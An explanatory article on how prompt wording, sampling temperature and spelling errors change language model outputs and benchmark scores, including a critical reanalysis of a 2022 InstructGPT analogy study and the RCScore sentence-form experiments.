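# How Prompt Wording, Sampling Temperature and Spelling Errors Change the Output of Large Language Models

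## How a prompt becomes an answer and a score

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chat products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. A person types a request, called the prompt, and the model generates a reply. The reply can change when the person writes "What is photosynthesis?" instead of "Explain photosynthesis", or leaves a letter out of a word. It can also change with a setting called temperature, which controls how much chance enters into the choice of words. Prompt sensitivity usually refers to how much a model's output, or its score on a test, changes when the wording, format or spelling of a request changes but the task stays the same.

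Prompt wording, temperature and spelling errors matter most in testing, because developers and buyers compare models by their scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks called items. If rewording the instructions moves a model's score by five points, a three-point lead over a rival is little evidence that the model is better. Following one request through the system shows where such changes can come from.

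### From text to tokens

The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that assigns a probability to each possible next word, given the words so far. After "So long and thanks for", the model gives "all" a high probability and "wasn't" a low one.

The model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A separate program, the tokenizer, splits the text into these tokens. Most tokenizers learn their vocabulary by byte-pair encoding, which starts from single characters, finds the two neighbouring pieces that occur together most often in a large sample of text, merges them into a new piece, and repeats. Jurafsky and Martin run it on the tiny sample "set new new renew reset renew". The first merge joins "n" and "e", and the second adds "w" to make "new" a single piece. After tens of thousands of merges on real text, most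 English words have their own token, and rarer words are split into several.

The cuts depend on details that a human reader would hardly notice. In the tokenizer of OpenAI's GPT-4o, "anyhow" in the middle of a sentence is one token, but "Anyhow" at the start is two, "Any" and "how". *Let's Build the GPT Tokenizer* (2025) shows that in the older GPT-2, the number 127 is one token and 677 is two. A misspelling can also split a familiar word into short, less familiar pieces. Each token has an identifying number, and the model receives only the list of those numbers.

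The model uses that list to compute a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A formula turns the logits into probabilities. The software then picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again, repeating these steps until the model produces a special token that marks the end. If the prompt is "Who wrote *The Origin of Species*?", "Charles" is a likely first token, and "Darwin" is a likely second token once "Charles" is part of the text. The model produces an answer because answers tend to follow questions in the text it learned from.

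A model trained only to predict web text might continue an exam question with another exam question instead of an answer, since many web pages list questions one after another. Developers therefore train it further on a large collection of questions and instructions, each paired with a suitable response. This is called instruction tuning. Because the collection includes commands as well as questions, phrased in many ways, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, call it counterintuitive that instruction-tuned models should react strongly to phrasing.

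### Temperature and the choice of a token

Temperature enters at the step from logits to probabilities. Write z_i for the logit of token i and T for the temperature. The probability of token i is then

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where the sum runs over every token in the vocabulary. The exponential makes each value positive, and the division makes them add up to 1. Suppose the vocabulary had only three tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0. At T = 1 the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the first token has probability 7.39 / 11.11, or about 0.67. Other temperatures give other values:

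| Temperature | Token with logit 2 | Token with logit 1 | Token with logit 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |

The tokens keep the same order in every row, as they would at any temperature above zero, but their relative odds change. The first token is 7.4 times as likely as the second at T = 0.5, 2.7 times as likely at T = 1 and 1.6 times as likely at T = 2.

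As T falls towards zero, the probability of the top token approaches 1. At T = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so software uses greedy decoding instead, taking the most probable token at every step. In principle, greedy decoding returns the same text each time for the same prompt, though real systems often don't. Jurafsky and Martin note that greedy text tends to be generic and repetitive, which is why chat systems usually draw tokens at random according to their probabilities. Testers often still prefer greedy decoding because they want repeatable results, and Hua and colleagues used it throughout.

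Default temperatures usually lie between 0.6 and 1.0, according to *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (La Rosa, 2026). In July 2026 the default was 0.6 in the configuration file of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 0.8 in the program llama.cpp, and 1.0 in the programming interfaces of OpenAI and Anthropic. Two people who send the same prompt at the default setting may therefore be using different temperatures.

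Random drawing can pick a token that makes no sense. A real vocabulary holds tens of thousands of such tokens at any given point, and although each is very improbable, their probabilities add up. If they total 0.1% at every step, a reply of 400 tokens has about a one-in-three chance of containing at least one of them. Replies of that length are ordinary. For example, the median in La Rosa's test on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice benchmark, was 398 tokens at temperature 0.7. Once a nonsensical token is drawn, it becomes part of the text from which the model continues.

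Truncation samplers deal with this by discarding the least probable tokens before the draw. Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens. Top-p keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least p. Min-p sets its cut-off relative to the most probable token, so a setting of 0.05 keeps tokens that are at least one-twentieth as probable as that one. Top-nσ works on the logits and drops tokens whose logits are more than n standard deviations below the highest. In the three-token example at T = 1, top-p with p = 0.9 keeps the first two tokens, since 0.67 + 0.24 = 0.91, and rescales them to 0.73 and 0.27. At T = 2 the first two add up to less than 0.9, so the same rule keeps all three. Top-k and top-nσ keep the same tokens at every temperature. Temperature alone therefore doesn't fully describe how a text was sampled. The sampler also matters, and with top-p or min-p, so does the order in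 which the software applies temperature and truncation.

### Changing the input and changing the draw

Rewording a prompt and misspelling a word both alter the tokens that go into the model. All the logits can shift as a result, and the most probable next token may become a different one, even under greedy decoding. Temperature leaves the input alone. For a given stretch of text the logits are the same at T = 0.2 and at T = 1.5, and only the draw from them differs. (This clean separation lasts until the first draw that comes out differently. From then on the two texts are different inputs, and the predictions part ways as well.)

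Researchers comparing two wordings can use greedy decoding, with one reply per prompt, and attribute most of the difference between replies to the wording. To compare two temperatures, they need several replies to each prompt, because two replies at T = 1 differ by chance even with the same prompt and settings.

Wording may matter to a model even when the task is the same because of how models learn. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, argued that a system trained mainly to predict internet text should do better when the text involved is probable, even on tasks where probability is irrelevant to the right answer. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, OpenAI's leading models at the time, on eleven tasks. GPT-4 decoded a simple letter-shifting cipher correctly 51% of the time when the hidden message was an ordinary sentence and 13% when it was an improbable string of words.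 The probability of the input had a smaller effect. When GPT-4 had to put sentences into a cipher, it got 21% of the probable ones right and 11% of the improbable ones.

These experiments varied the sentence the model had to process, which is a bigger change than rephrasing the instruction around it, and the models are now three years old. Still, the results make it plausible that an unusual phrasing or a misspelled word could reduce accuracy by some amount, because it makes the text less probable. Finding out how large the effect is in an instruction-tuned model requires measuring it directly.

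### When two prompts ask for the same thing

Such a measurement is fair only if the correct answer stays the same. A meaning-preserving change alters a prompt without changing the correct answer or the information needed to reach it. Each altered version of the prompt is called a variant.

The same multiple-choice question can be presented in different ways. One variant labels the options A, B, C and D and ends with "Give the letter of the correct answer". Another labels them 1 to 4 and ends with "Which option is right? Reply with its number". The question, options and correct choice are the same, so a person who knew the answer to one version would know it for the other. Hua and colleagues built their test from twelve templates that differed in similar ways.

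It is less clear that "What is photosynthesis?" and "Explain photosynthesis" ask for the same thing, though people casually treat them as interchangeable. The first is a question prompt, and a one-sentence definition answers it completely. The second is an imperative prompt, a request phrased as a command, and seems to ask for an account of how the process works. If a model answers the first in thirty words and the second in three hundred, it may be responding to a real difference between the requests. An experimenter who compares both replies with the same reference answer will record a gap in quality, but it would be a mistake to call the whole gap a failure of robustness.

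Spelling errors raise the same difficulty. Most leave the meaning recoverable, but some change it. Experimenters generally use synthetic typos, which a program inserts by deleting, swapping, adding or replacing characters. Swapping two letters at random can turn "causal" into "casual", and deleting a digit from the dose in a medical question may change the correct answer. So unless someone has checked that the altered questions are still answerable, a fall in accuracy may come partly from the model handling typos badly and partly from questions whose meaning has changed.

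### Four ways to score an output

Once the model has its prompt, the tester needs a rule that turns the output into a number.

In log-likelihood scoring, the tester feeds in the question and looks up the probability of each answer option as the next piece of text, without having the model write anything. The item counts as correct if the right option has the highest probability. For example, to classify the sentence "I like Jackie Chan", Jurafsky and Martin compare the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" after the words "The sentiment of the sentence 'I like Jackie Chan' is:". If an option has several tokens, the tester multiplies their probabilities, or equivalently adds their logarithms. This puts long options at a disadvantage because each extra factor is at most 1, so some testers correct for length. The method takes little compute and involves no random draw. With one-token options,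 temperature can't affect the result either, because it never changes how the tokens rank by probability. However, the options may be text the model would hardly ever write. A chat model whose natural reply begins "The correct answer is" assigns little probability to a bare "B", and the ranking among several small probabilities may shift with the prompt's wording for reasons unrelated to knowledge.

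The second method lets the model write its reply, then extracts the final answer with a parser, a program that follows fixed rules. The parser in La Rosa's experiments follows the conventions of lm-eval-harness, the software used to produce many published scores. It first looks for the exact words "The final answer is" followed directly by the answer. Llama-3.1-8B ended one word problem that way, with the number 26, and the parser marked it correct. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B set its answer of 230 in bold type. The asterisks around the number didn't fit the pattern, but a fallback rule took the last number in the reply, and the item still counted as correct. On a multiple-choice item, the same model wrote the letter J in bold. The parser looked for a letter in parentheses, found none, and marked the item wrong, whether or not J was the right choice.

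La Rosa had another model label 26 parsing failures, and 15 of them, like the last example, contained a clear answer in an unexpected form. The fallback rule can also go wrong. A nonsensical reply usually contains a number somewhere, and the parser grades that number as if it were an answer.

Explanations and summaries have no single correct string to extract, so testers often compare the output with a reference text that a person wrote. ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that the two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed. METEOR matches individual words, accepts stems and synonyms, and lowers the score when the matching words come in a different order. BLEURT is a small language model trained on human ratings of sentence pairs to predict the rating a person would give. Word-matching scores can be low for a good paraphrase. If the reference is "Plants turn light into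 sugar" and the output is "Plants make sugar from light", the longest shared sequence is two words out of five ("plants … light" or "plants … sugar"). The ROUGE-L score is therefore 0.4, although the sentences mean nearly the same thing.

The fourth method is an LLM judge, a second language model that marks the reply. Hua and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash the question, the correct answer and the reply, and asked it whether the reply matched the correct answer in meaning. A judge like this can correctly mark a reply that contains a bold J or an unexpected synonym. However, it requires an extra model run for every item and can make mistakes, and someone has to choose the wording of its prompt too.

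The scoring method affects how sensitive a model appears to be to prompt wording. A new wording can change the form of a reply, such as from a single letter to a full sentence, without changing its content. Measured accuracy then drops with a strict parser but not with a judge.

### The margin of error on a score

Even a perfect scoring rule leaves an accuracy uncertain, because a benchmark holds only so many items. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items as a random sample from a much larger imaginary pool of similar questions. If a model answers a fraction p of n items correctly, the standard error of that fraction is

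√( p(1 − p) / n )

and the range from 1.96 standard errors below the score to 1.96 above it is the usual 95% confidence interval. Miller's example is a fictional model that scores 65.5% on the 5,000 questions of MATH, a mathematics benchmark. The standard error is √(0.655 × 0.345 / 5,000), or about 0.7 percentage points, and the interval runs from roughly 64.2% to 66.8%.

Small tests are far less precise. With 50 items, the number per task in La Rosa's experiments, the same 65.5% score would have a standard error of 6.7 points and an interval of about 13 points either way. The formula is also unreliable at that size because it relies on the central limit theorem, an approximation that holds for large samples. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) puts the minimum at a few hundred items. La Rosa instead estimated the uncertainty by resampling the 50 items many times.

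When the model answers each item once, the standard error reflects variation from the choice of benchmark questions and, if the model samples its tokens at random, from that sampling. It doesn't include variation from the wording of the instructions, because the wording was the same for every item. A test with a million questions would have a tiny standard error but could still give a different score under another prompt. To include the variation between prompts, the test must be run with more than one prompt.

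The figure "65.5% on MATH" was obtained with one wording, one temperature and sampler, and correctly spelled questions, but people read it as a fact about the model. Users will phrase their requests in many ways and mistype some of them. A tester can find out whether the figure holds for those users only by rerunning the test with different wording, settings and spelling.

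## The 2022 InstructGPT study that tested all three changes

In *Analogy Generation by Prompting Large Language Models*, Bhavya, Xiong and Zhai (2022) tested how prompt wording, temperature and spelling errors affected the analogies InstructGPT wrote to explain school science. InstructGPT was OpenAI's family of instruction-tuned models based on GPT-3. The researchers concluded that it was sensitive to all three changes, particularly to whether the prompt was a question or a command.

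OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists shutdown dates of 4 January 2024 for InstructGPT and 28 September 2026 for its recommended replacement, so outsiders can't repeat the test on the same system. However, the paper gives scores, settings and reply lengths in enough detail to check how much of each effect came from the model and how much from the metric or the design.

### The task and the scale

An analogy explains one concept, the target, through a more familiar one, the source. If a teacher compares ligase, an enzyme that joins molecules, to a sewing machine, ligase is the target and the sewing machine is the source. The researchers gave the model two tasks. In one, the prompt named only the target, and the model had to find a source and explain the similarity. In the other, the prompt named both concepts, and the model only had to explain the similarity.

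To collect analogies for comparison, the researchers searched homework sites such as Chegg.com and Study.com for questions that asked students to create an analogy, and copied the answers. This gave them 148 reference analogies for 109 high-school science concepts, averaging 62 words each.

The researchers wrote five prompts for the task without a source. Four were commands, such as "Explain X using an analogy", and one was a question, "What analogy is used to explain X?" For the task with a source, they wrote four commands and three questions. Six of these seven formed matching pairs, such as "Explain how X is analogous to Y" and "How is X analogous to Y?"

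Most of the tests used Davinci, the largest InstructGPT model, with 175 billion parameters. In total, models of four sizes produced about 31,000 analogies. That was too many for people to read, so the researchers scored them with BLEURT as the main metric and ROUGE-L and METEOR as secondary ones.

BLEURT scores are hard to interpret on their own. Google Research, which maintains the software, warns that different versions of BLEURT give different scores and that all of them are noisy. Bhavya and colleagues provided a baseline by also scoring the same replies against a reference for another, randomly chosen concept. Without a source and at low temperature, these mismatched pairs scored between 0.338 and 0.375, while the correct pairs scored between 0.427 and 0.462. For any one prompt, the correct pairs scored only about 0.09 higher than the mismatched ones. On this scale, which runs roughly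 from 0 to 1, a gap of 0.03 between two prompts is therefore about a third of the difference between matching a reply with the right concept and matching it with a random one.

### Questions scored lower than commands

The low-temperature results without a source were as follows:

| Prompt | BLEURT, correct reference | BLEURT, random reference | Average words in reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain X using an analogy. | 0.460 | 0.375 | 39.7 |
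| Create an analogy to explain X. | 0.451 | 0.359 | 32.7 |
| Using an analogy, explain X. | 0.462 | 0.362 | 40.1 |
| Use an analogy to explain X. | 0.451 | 0.358 | 36.5 |
| What analogy is used to explain X? | 0.427 | 0.338 | 32.5 |

The question prompt scored lowest, 0.024 below the weakest commands and 0.035 below the best. The gap was smaller when the prompt supplied the source, with the three questions scoring 0.497 to 0.500 and the four commands 0.504 to 0.515. Bhavya and colleagues suggested that the difference might be an artefact of how OpenAI had trained InstructGPT, and left this for others to investigate.

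Synonyms and word order had less effect on the average score. Moving "using an analogy" from the end of the sentence to the beginning changed BLEURT by 0.002. Among the commands with a source, "analogous to" scored 0.515, "similar to" 0.506 and "like" 0.504, and the paper found no significant difference between such synonyms. It still recommended "precise and direct prompts" because the top prompt in each task contained the word "analogy" or "analogous", but differences this small are weak support for a rule about prompting.

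Replies can also differ when the averages are equal. With the command "Explain how X is analogous to Y", Davinci wrote 44 words on average. Replacing "analogous to" with "like" cut that to 33, and turning the original command into a question cut it to 35. The synonym shortened the replies slightly more, although the paper classes synonyms as the milder change.

The researchers checked for hidden differences of this kind with Kendall's tau, a measure of how closely two rankings agree. It is calculated by checking, for every pair of concepts, whether the same one scored higher under both prompts. A tau of 1 means that the concepts rank in the same order from easiest to hardest under both prompts, and a tau of 0 means that the two rankings are unrelated. The rankings for "analogous to" and "similar to" agreed more closely than those for "analogous to" and "like". The researchers attribute this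 to the word "to", which the first two prompts share. Reply length could also explain it, since "analogous to" and "similar to" drew replies of about the same length and "like" drew shorter ones.

### Did the question prompt draw worse analogies?

"What analogy is used to explain X?" differs slightly from "Explain X using an analogy". It presupposes that a customary analogy exists, and naming that analogy is a complete answer. The paper opens with an example from a pilot test. InstructGPT's nine-word answer to "What is analogous to natural selection?" named artificial selection, which was the expected source. Its answer to "Explain natural selection using a well-known analogy" was instead 136 words about shaking a jar of mixed nuts, ending in a comparison with a sieve.

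A metric that compares replies with 62-word references could easily mark down the first kind of answer. BLEURT may be especially prone to this. In *BLEURT*, Sellam, Das and Parikh (2020) trained the metric on millions of altered Wikipedia sentences before training it on human ratings. They randomly dropped words from some of the sentences so that it would recognise truncated output, and it may therefore score a short reply as if it were a long one with pieces missing. Not all learned metrics favour length. According to *Penalizing Length* (2025), metrics that score a translation without any reference give longer translations lower scores than human assessors' ratings warrant.

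BLEURT uses a reference, so the result in *Penalizing Length* may not apply to it. That result is still a reason to measure the effect of length instead of assuming its direction.

The reply lengths in the paper's appendix only partly support the idea that questions scored lower because their replies were shorter. For prompts with a source, the lengths fit this idea. In two of the three matched pairs, they differed by 9 or 10 words, and the question scored 0.016 and 0.009 lower. In the third pair, the lengths differed by about a word at most, and the gap in score was only 0.004. For prompts without a source, the question drew replies of 32.5 words on average and "Create an analogy to explain X" drew 32.7, yet the command scored 0.024 higher. The nine-word reply was therefore not typical of the main experiment, and average length can't explain the largest gap the study found.

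The random references are more informative. The question scored 0.029 below the average of the four commands against the correct references, and 0.026 below against references for the wrong concepts. Since nearly all of the shortfall remained when the reference was about something else, it can't have come mainly from the question drawing less relevant content. Something about the general form of the replies lowered the score. That could be a harmless difference, such as another opening phrase, or a real defect, such as naming an analogy without developing it. BLEURT scores don't distinguish between these, because every reference, right or wrong, is a developed analogy.

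The paper's checks on its metrics include a cleaner comparison of commands and questions. The researchers also ran prompts that didn't ask for an analogy, including "Explain X" and "What is X?" At low temperature these scored 0.434 and 0.430, so switching from command to question lowered the score by 0.004, about a seventh of the shortfall in the main task. Both plain prompts also scored above the question that asked for an analogy. The form of the sentence alone seems to have mattered much less than the particular question the researchers chose.

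In the pilot test, questions even did better than commands. The researchers ran seven prompts on ten well-known science analogies and judged by hand whether each reply contained a valid one. The paper doesn't group these prompts by form, but three were questions and four were commands. The questions produced 29 valid analogies out of 30, and the commands 30 out of 40. Ten concepts are too few to show that questions were better, and a familiar analogy counted as valid even without a justification, which favours short replies. Still, these are the paper's only human-judged results broken down by prompt, and they give no sign that questions did worse.

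### A "high temperature" that changed four settings

For the low setting, Bhavya and colleagues set the temperature to zero, made no other adjustments, and took one reply per prompt. For the high setting, they raised the temperature to 0.85 and added a frequency penalty of 1.24 and a presence penalty of 1.71 to discourage repetition. The software generated three replies and kept the best. They repeated this five times and averaged the scores.

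Both penalties lower the logits of tokens that the model has already used. OpenAI's *Advanced usage* gives the rule, which in the notation used earlier is

new z_i = z_i − c_i × (frequency penalty) − (presence penalty, if c_i > 0)

where c_i is the number of times that token i has already appeared in the reply. With the study's values, a token loses 1.24 + 1.71 = 2.95 after its first use and 5.43 after its third. If the software subtracts the penalty before it divides by the temperature, a single earlier use cuts a token's odds against an unused rival by a factor of about 32. The rule covers every token, including "the" and the name of the concept under discussion. The same guide recommends penalties of about 0.1 to 1 for mild use and warns that values up to 2 can noticeably degrade the text.

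In OpenAI's interface, the "best" reply is the one with the highest log probability per token, according to OpenAI's *Create completion*. If the study used that option to keep the best of three replies, as its description suggests, it selected the most predictable of the three, which worked against the raised temperature's effect of making the text less predictable.

BLEURT fell for ten of the twelve prompts under the high setting, stayed level for one and rose for the question without a source. Most changes were small, and the largest was a drop from 0.515 to 0.502 for "Explain how X is analogous to Y". ROUGE-L fell for eleven of the twelve prompts, but METEOR rose for all twelve, including from 0.126 to 0.156 for the question without a source.

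METEOR gives more weight to how much of the reference the reply covers than to how much of the reply matches the reference, so a longer reply with more varied words tends to score higher. Without a source, replies under the high setting were 2 to 8 words longer for every prompt, and the penalties pushed the model towards words it had not yet used. This could explain the rise in METEOR even if the analogies were no better. The paper bases its advice to use a low temperature on BLEURT, but the METEOR scores for the same replies support the opposite advice.

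Neither conclusion shows the effect of temperature alone. To measure that, the researchers would have needed a run at a temperature of 0.85 with no penalties or selection, and ideally another at zero with the penalties on. Later temperature tests vary only the temperature.

The design also makes a second result hard to interpret. Scores from different prompts agreed more closely under the high setting. The researchers took this as a sign that the model was less sensitive to wording at that setting, but found it puzzling because they had expected randomness to reduce the agreement. Averaging may explain the result, since each high-setting score was an average over five replies, while each low-setting score came from one. Averages contain less noise, and less noisy scores correlate more strongly even if the model is just as sensitive to wording.

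The paper supports higher temperatures for creative work with a single example. The prompt asked how a frog's breathing is analogous to blowing up a balloon. The low-temperature answer never mentioned frogs and included the phrase "the rubber of your lungs". The high-temperature answer did discuss the frog, but it also included the claim that breathing in raises the air pressure inside your lungs, which is true of frogs but not of people. The researchers chose this example because the high temperature had done much better on it, so it can't show how often a higher temperature gives a much better answer.

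### Misspelling the one word that mattered

To test spelling, the researchers put one synthetic typo at a time into the name of the target concept. Their program deleted a character, swapped two neighbouring ones, inserted a random letter or replaced a character. It changed only characters inside the name, and left names of fewer than three characters alone. The rest of the prompt stayed correctly spelled. Bhavya and colleagues ran this test without a source and at the low setting, and averaged BLEURT over three runs:

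| Prompt | Correct | Delete | Swap | Insert | Replace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explain X using an analogy. | 0.460 | 0.438 | 0.437 | 0.436 | 0.429 |
| Create an analogy to explain X. | 0.451 | 0.431 | 0.434 | 0.442 | 0.427 |
| Using an analogy, explain X. | 0.462 | 0.444 | 0.445 | 0.447 | 0.440 |
| Use an analogy to explain X. | 0.451 | 0.438 | 0.437 | 0.441 | 0.435 |
| What analogy is used to explain X? | 0.427 | 0.423 | 0.424 | 0.428 | 0.416 |

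Replacement lowered the score most for every prompt, by about 3 to 7%. Insertion lowered it least for four of the five prompts, perhaps because it leaves all the original letters in place. The percentages understate the damage because even a reply about the wrong concept scores well above zero. For "Explain X using an analogy", replacement lowered the score by 0.031, more than a third of the 0.085 difference between the scores for correct and random references.

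The test was harsh because a misspelling could obscure the only word that identified the subject. In "Explain ligase using an analogy", replacing one letter can turn "ligase" into "lipase", a different enzyme that breaks down fats. A model that then explained lipase well would lose points for answering the prompt it received. The paper doesn't report how often an edit produced another real term. It also doesn't separate short names from long ones, although one wrong letter obscures the target "nadh" far more than the target "specialization and communication in a cell".

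None of the edits lowered the question prompt's score by a statistically significant amount. The score had room to fall, since it was 0.089 above the same prompt's score with random references, about the same margin as for the commands. Still, the result doesn't prove that questions resist typos. Replacement lowered the question's score by 0.011, which was not significant, and lowered the score of "Use an analogy to explain X" by 0.016, which was. The study never tested whether those two losses differed, and a gap of 0.005 could easily be due to chance.

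### Eighty-six tests and one missing breakdown

The paper tests for significance with t-tests, which estimate how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. Its tables on wording, temperature and typos contain 86 of these tests, and it mentions no correction for running so many. If none of the effects were real, about four tests would still be expected to pass the usual threshold of p < 0.05. Since 37 passed, chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, even though many of the tests reuse the same replies. Chance could still explain some of the individual results, and readers can't tell which results would pass a stricter test because the paper gives only thresholds, not exact p-values.

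Another problem is that the researchers compared each wording and temperature setting with the best-scoring one in the same column. The top score among ten or fourteen is probably partly due to luck, which exaggerates its lead. For prompts with a source, they compared the low-temperature questions only with the top command, which scored 0.515. On BLEURT, just one of the three questions differed from it at p < 0.05. The other commands scored 0.504 to 0.506, much closer to the questions. The paper reports that questions and statements differ significantly, but its discussion of synonyms then lists "Explain how X is analogous to Y" and "How is X analogous to Y?" as a pair with no significant difference.

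The researchers had seventeen workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, judge whether each of 1,407 analogies was meaningful, with three workers per analogy. The sample included replies to every prompt, so the ratings could have shown whether the questions drew worse analogies. But the paper reports the results only by model size and task, and its appendix doesn't break them down by prompt either. The workers saw only replies from the low temperature setting, so their ratings can't show the effect of temperature.

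The ratings do give reason for caution about BLEURT. Workers found 70% of Davinci's analogies meaningful when the model generated its own source, and 54% when the prompt supplied one. On the 21 concepts that both tasks shared, the figures were 67% and 54%. The best BLEURT scores were in the opposite order, at 0.462 without a source and 0.515 with one. A reply that repeats the source named in the prompt already resembles the reference, whether or not its reasoning makes sense. Before the main experiment, the researchers had counted higher scores with a source as evidence that the metric worked, because they expected the extra information to help the model.

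### What the study left open

The typo test provides the strongest evidence of the three because only the spelling changed. It supports the claim that one wrong letter in the key term made InstructGPT's replies less like the references. The wording test shows that one particular question produced a different kind of reply than four commands did, but not whether those replies were worse. The temperature test can't support a conclusion about temperature.

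Bhavya and colleagues acknowledged that their references were few and came from a single domain, and proposed further testing of natural spelling mistakes, grammar and prompt length. Later researchers have also compared questions and commands on tasks with a definite correct answer, where a short reply doesn't necessarily lose points. The missing breakdown may not need a new experiment, because the researchers published their rated analogies. Anyone could sort these by prompt and see whether people also rated the replies to commands higher.

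## Questions, commands and statements compared

InstructGPT scored lower with a question than with commands, but the question also asked for something slightly different. To test sentence form alone, an experimenter has to keep the task the same and change only the grammar. This is awkward with questions, because people use them both to get information and to request actions.

### Three kinds of request

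Šekrst and Karlić (2026), in *How to Do Things with Prompts*, classify requests to ChatGPT by what the user wants as well as by grammar. "Who wrote this song" is an information question, so supplying the missing fact completes the exchange. "Can you translate this song?" is also a question, but "yes" would be a useless reply because the user is politely requesting the same task as in the command "Translate the song."

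"Could you explain photosynthesis?" and "Explain photosynthesis" ask for the same thing, so a consistent difference in the quality of the replies would show that grammar matters. "What is photosynthesis?" doesn't belong in that comparison because it asks for less. Tests with definite answers can compare all three kinds of request, because the wording doesn't change the right answer. For example, "What is 17 × 24?" and "Calculate 17 × 24" both call for 408.

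A prompt's politeness and its grammatical form can also change together. *Should We Respect LLMs?* (2024) used eight versions of one instruction, from "Could you please answer the question below?" through a plain command to one that calls the model a "scum bag". If scores differ between the most polite and the rudest versions, the cause could be the question form, the word "please" or the insult.

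### No general winner in 2023

Leidinger, van Rooij and Shutova (2023) ran an early controlled comparison in *The language of prompting*. For each task, they wrote ten prompts in three parallel forms, such as "Do you find this movie review positive?", "Tell me if you find this movie review positive" and "You find this movie review positive." They tested five models on six datasets with log-likelihood scoring. The models chose between fixed answers such as yes and no, so the question and the command called for the same response.

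Statements usually did worst, perhaps because a sentence like the third one states an answer instead of asking for one. Questions and commands each had the higher average in 15 of the 30 combinations of model and dataset in the paper's tables. OPT 1.3b, a small model without instruction tuning, did 11 points better with questions on one set of film reviews and 16 points better with commands on another, although both sets used the same prompts. The two instruction-tuned models did better with commands in 8 of their 12 comparisons, by less than 3 points in all but one.

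### RCScore: one task in four sentence forms

*RCScore* (Jang, Ahn and Shin, 2025) repeated the comparison with newer models and harder tasks. It tested ten open instruction-tuned models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, from Google's Gemma 3, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 and Meta's Llama 3 families. The four benchmarks were AIME 2024 (30 problems from an American mathematics competition), MATH-500 (500 competition problems), GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and GPQA-Diamond (198 graduate-level science questions, here without the usual answer options).

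The researchers left each problem untouched and varied only two sentences of instructions. They call these a prefix, although their code puts them after the problem:

| | Statement | Question | Exclamation | Command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How to work | The problem should be solved step by step. | Could you solve the problem step by step? | How important it is to solve the problem step by step! | Solve the problem step by step. |
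| How to answer | The answer is to be suggested in the following format. | Would you suggest the answer in the following format? | What a necessity it is to suggest the answer in the following format! | Suggest the answer in the following format. |

The question here is a polite request for the same act as the command. The statement also requests that act, in the style of an exam paper. Most users would not write anything like the exclamation.

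Each model ran with both greedy decoding and what the paper calls beam search. Beam search follows several candidate texts at once and keeps the most probable. The beam search setting used a temperature of 1.0, top-k of 50 and top-p of 0.9.

According to the paper's abstract, instruction style can shift accuracy by up to 16.7 points. That figure comes from Qwen 2.5-72B on AIME at temperature 1.0, where the model scored 30.0% with the statement and 13.3% with the exclamation. It scored 23.3% with each of the other two forms, the question and the command. Under greedy decoding, the same model's gap shrank to 6.7 points, with 26.7% for the question and 20.0% for the other three forms. Three smaller Qwen models had gaps of 10 points under greedy decoding.

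The appendix gives every score, and averaging them over the ten models leaves very little between the forms:

| Benchmark | Decoding | Statement | Question | Exclamation | Command |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Temperature 1.0 | 14.7 | 14.0 | 15.0 | 14.3 |
| AIME 2024 | Greedy | 15.0 | 15.3 | 15.3 | 14.3 |
| MATH-500 | Temperature 1.0 | 62.2 | 61.8 | 61.3 | 62.8 |
| MATH-500 | Greedy | 61.2 | 60.9 | 61.2 | 60.9 |
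| GSM8K | Temperature 1.0 | 88.1 | 87.5 | 87.6 | 88.3 |
| GSM8K | Greedy | 89.1 | 88.5 | 88.4 | 89.0 |

On GPQA-Diamond, every form averaged between 4 and 5%, which is too low to tell them apart. GSM8K came closest to showing a pattern. The command beat the polite question there for eight of the ten models at temperature 1.0, and for six, with one tie, under greedy decoding, but its average lead was less than a point.

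Individual models have a best form in each column, but it often changes with the decoding method. On AIME, the question was Llama 3.1-8B's best form at temperature 1.0 and its worst under greedy decoding. The statement was Qwen 2.5-72B's best form at temperature 1.0 but tied for last under greedy decoding. If a model consistently did better with statements, that advantage should remain when the decoding method changes.

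### What thirty problems can show

Each AIME problem is worth 3.3 points, so the 16.7-point gap is five problems and the 6.7-point gap is two. For a model that scores 20% on 30 problems, Miller's formula gives a standard error of √(0.2 × 0.8 / 30), or 7.3 points. The highest of four independent draws from a normal distribution exceeds the lowest by 2.06 standard deviations on average, or 15 points here. A tester who gave such a model the same prompt four times, with 30 new problems each time, should therefore expect the best and worst scores to differ by nearly 16.7 points.

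Jang and colleagues reused the same 30 problems for every form, which makes 15 points an upper bound. Write p_i for the model's chance of solving problem i, and p for the average of these chances. Then

p(1 − p) = average of p_i(1 − p_i) + variance of the p_i

Miller's formula uses the left-hand side. The variance on the right reflects how much the problems differ in difficulty, and it matters only if the test might have contained other problems. When the problems are fixed, only the first term on the right contributes to differences in score between runs. For example, suppose a model always solves four problems, solves another four half the time and never solves the remaining 22. Its average score is still 20%, but only the results on the second four problems vary. The standard error is therefore 3.3 points instead of 7.3, and the expected gap between the highest and lowest of four runs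 is about 7 points instead of 15.

Real models fall in between. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) reports 128 runs of one reasoning model on each AIME 2024 problem, divided into 16 sets of eight. The average score was 27.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.0 points between sets. That implies a standard deviation of about 5.7 points (2.0 × √8) for single runs, compared with 8.2 from Miller's formula.

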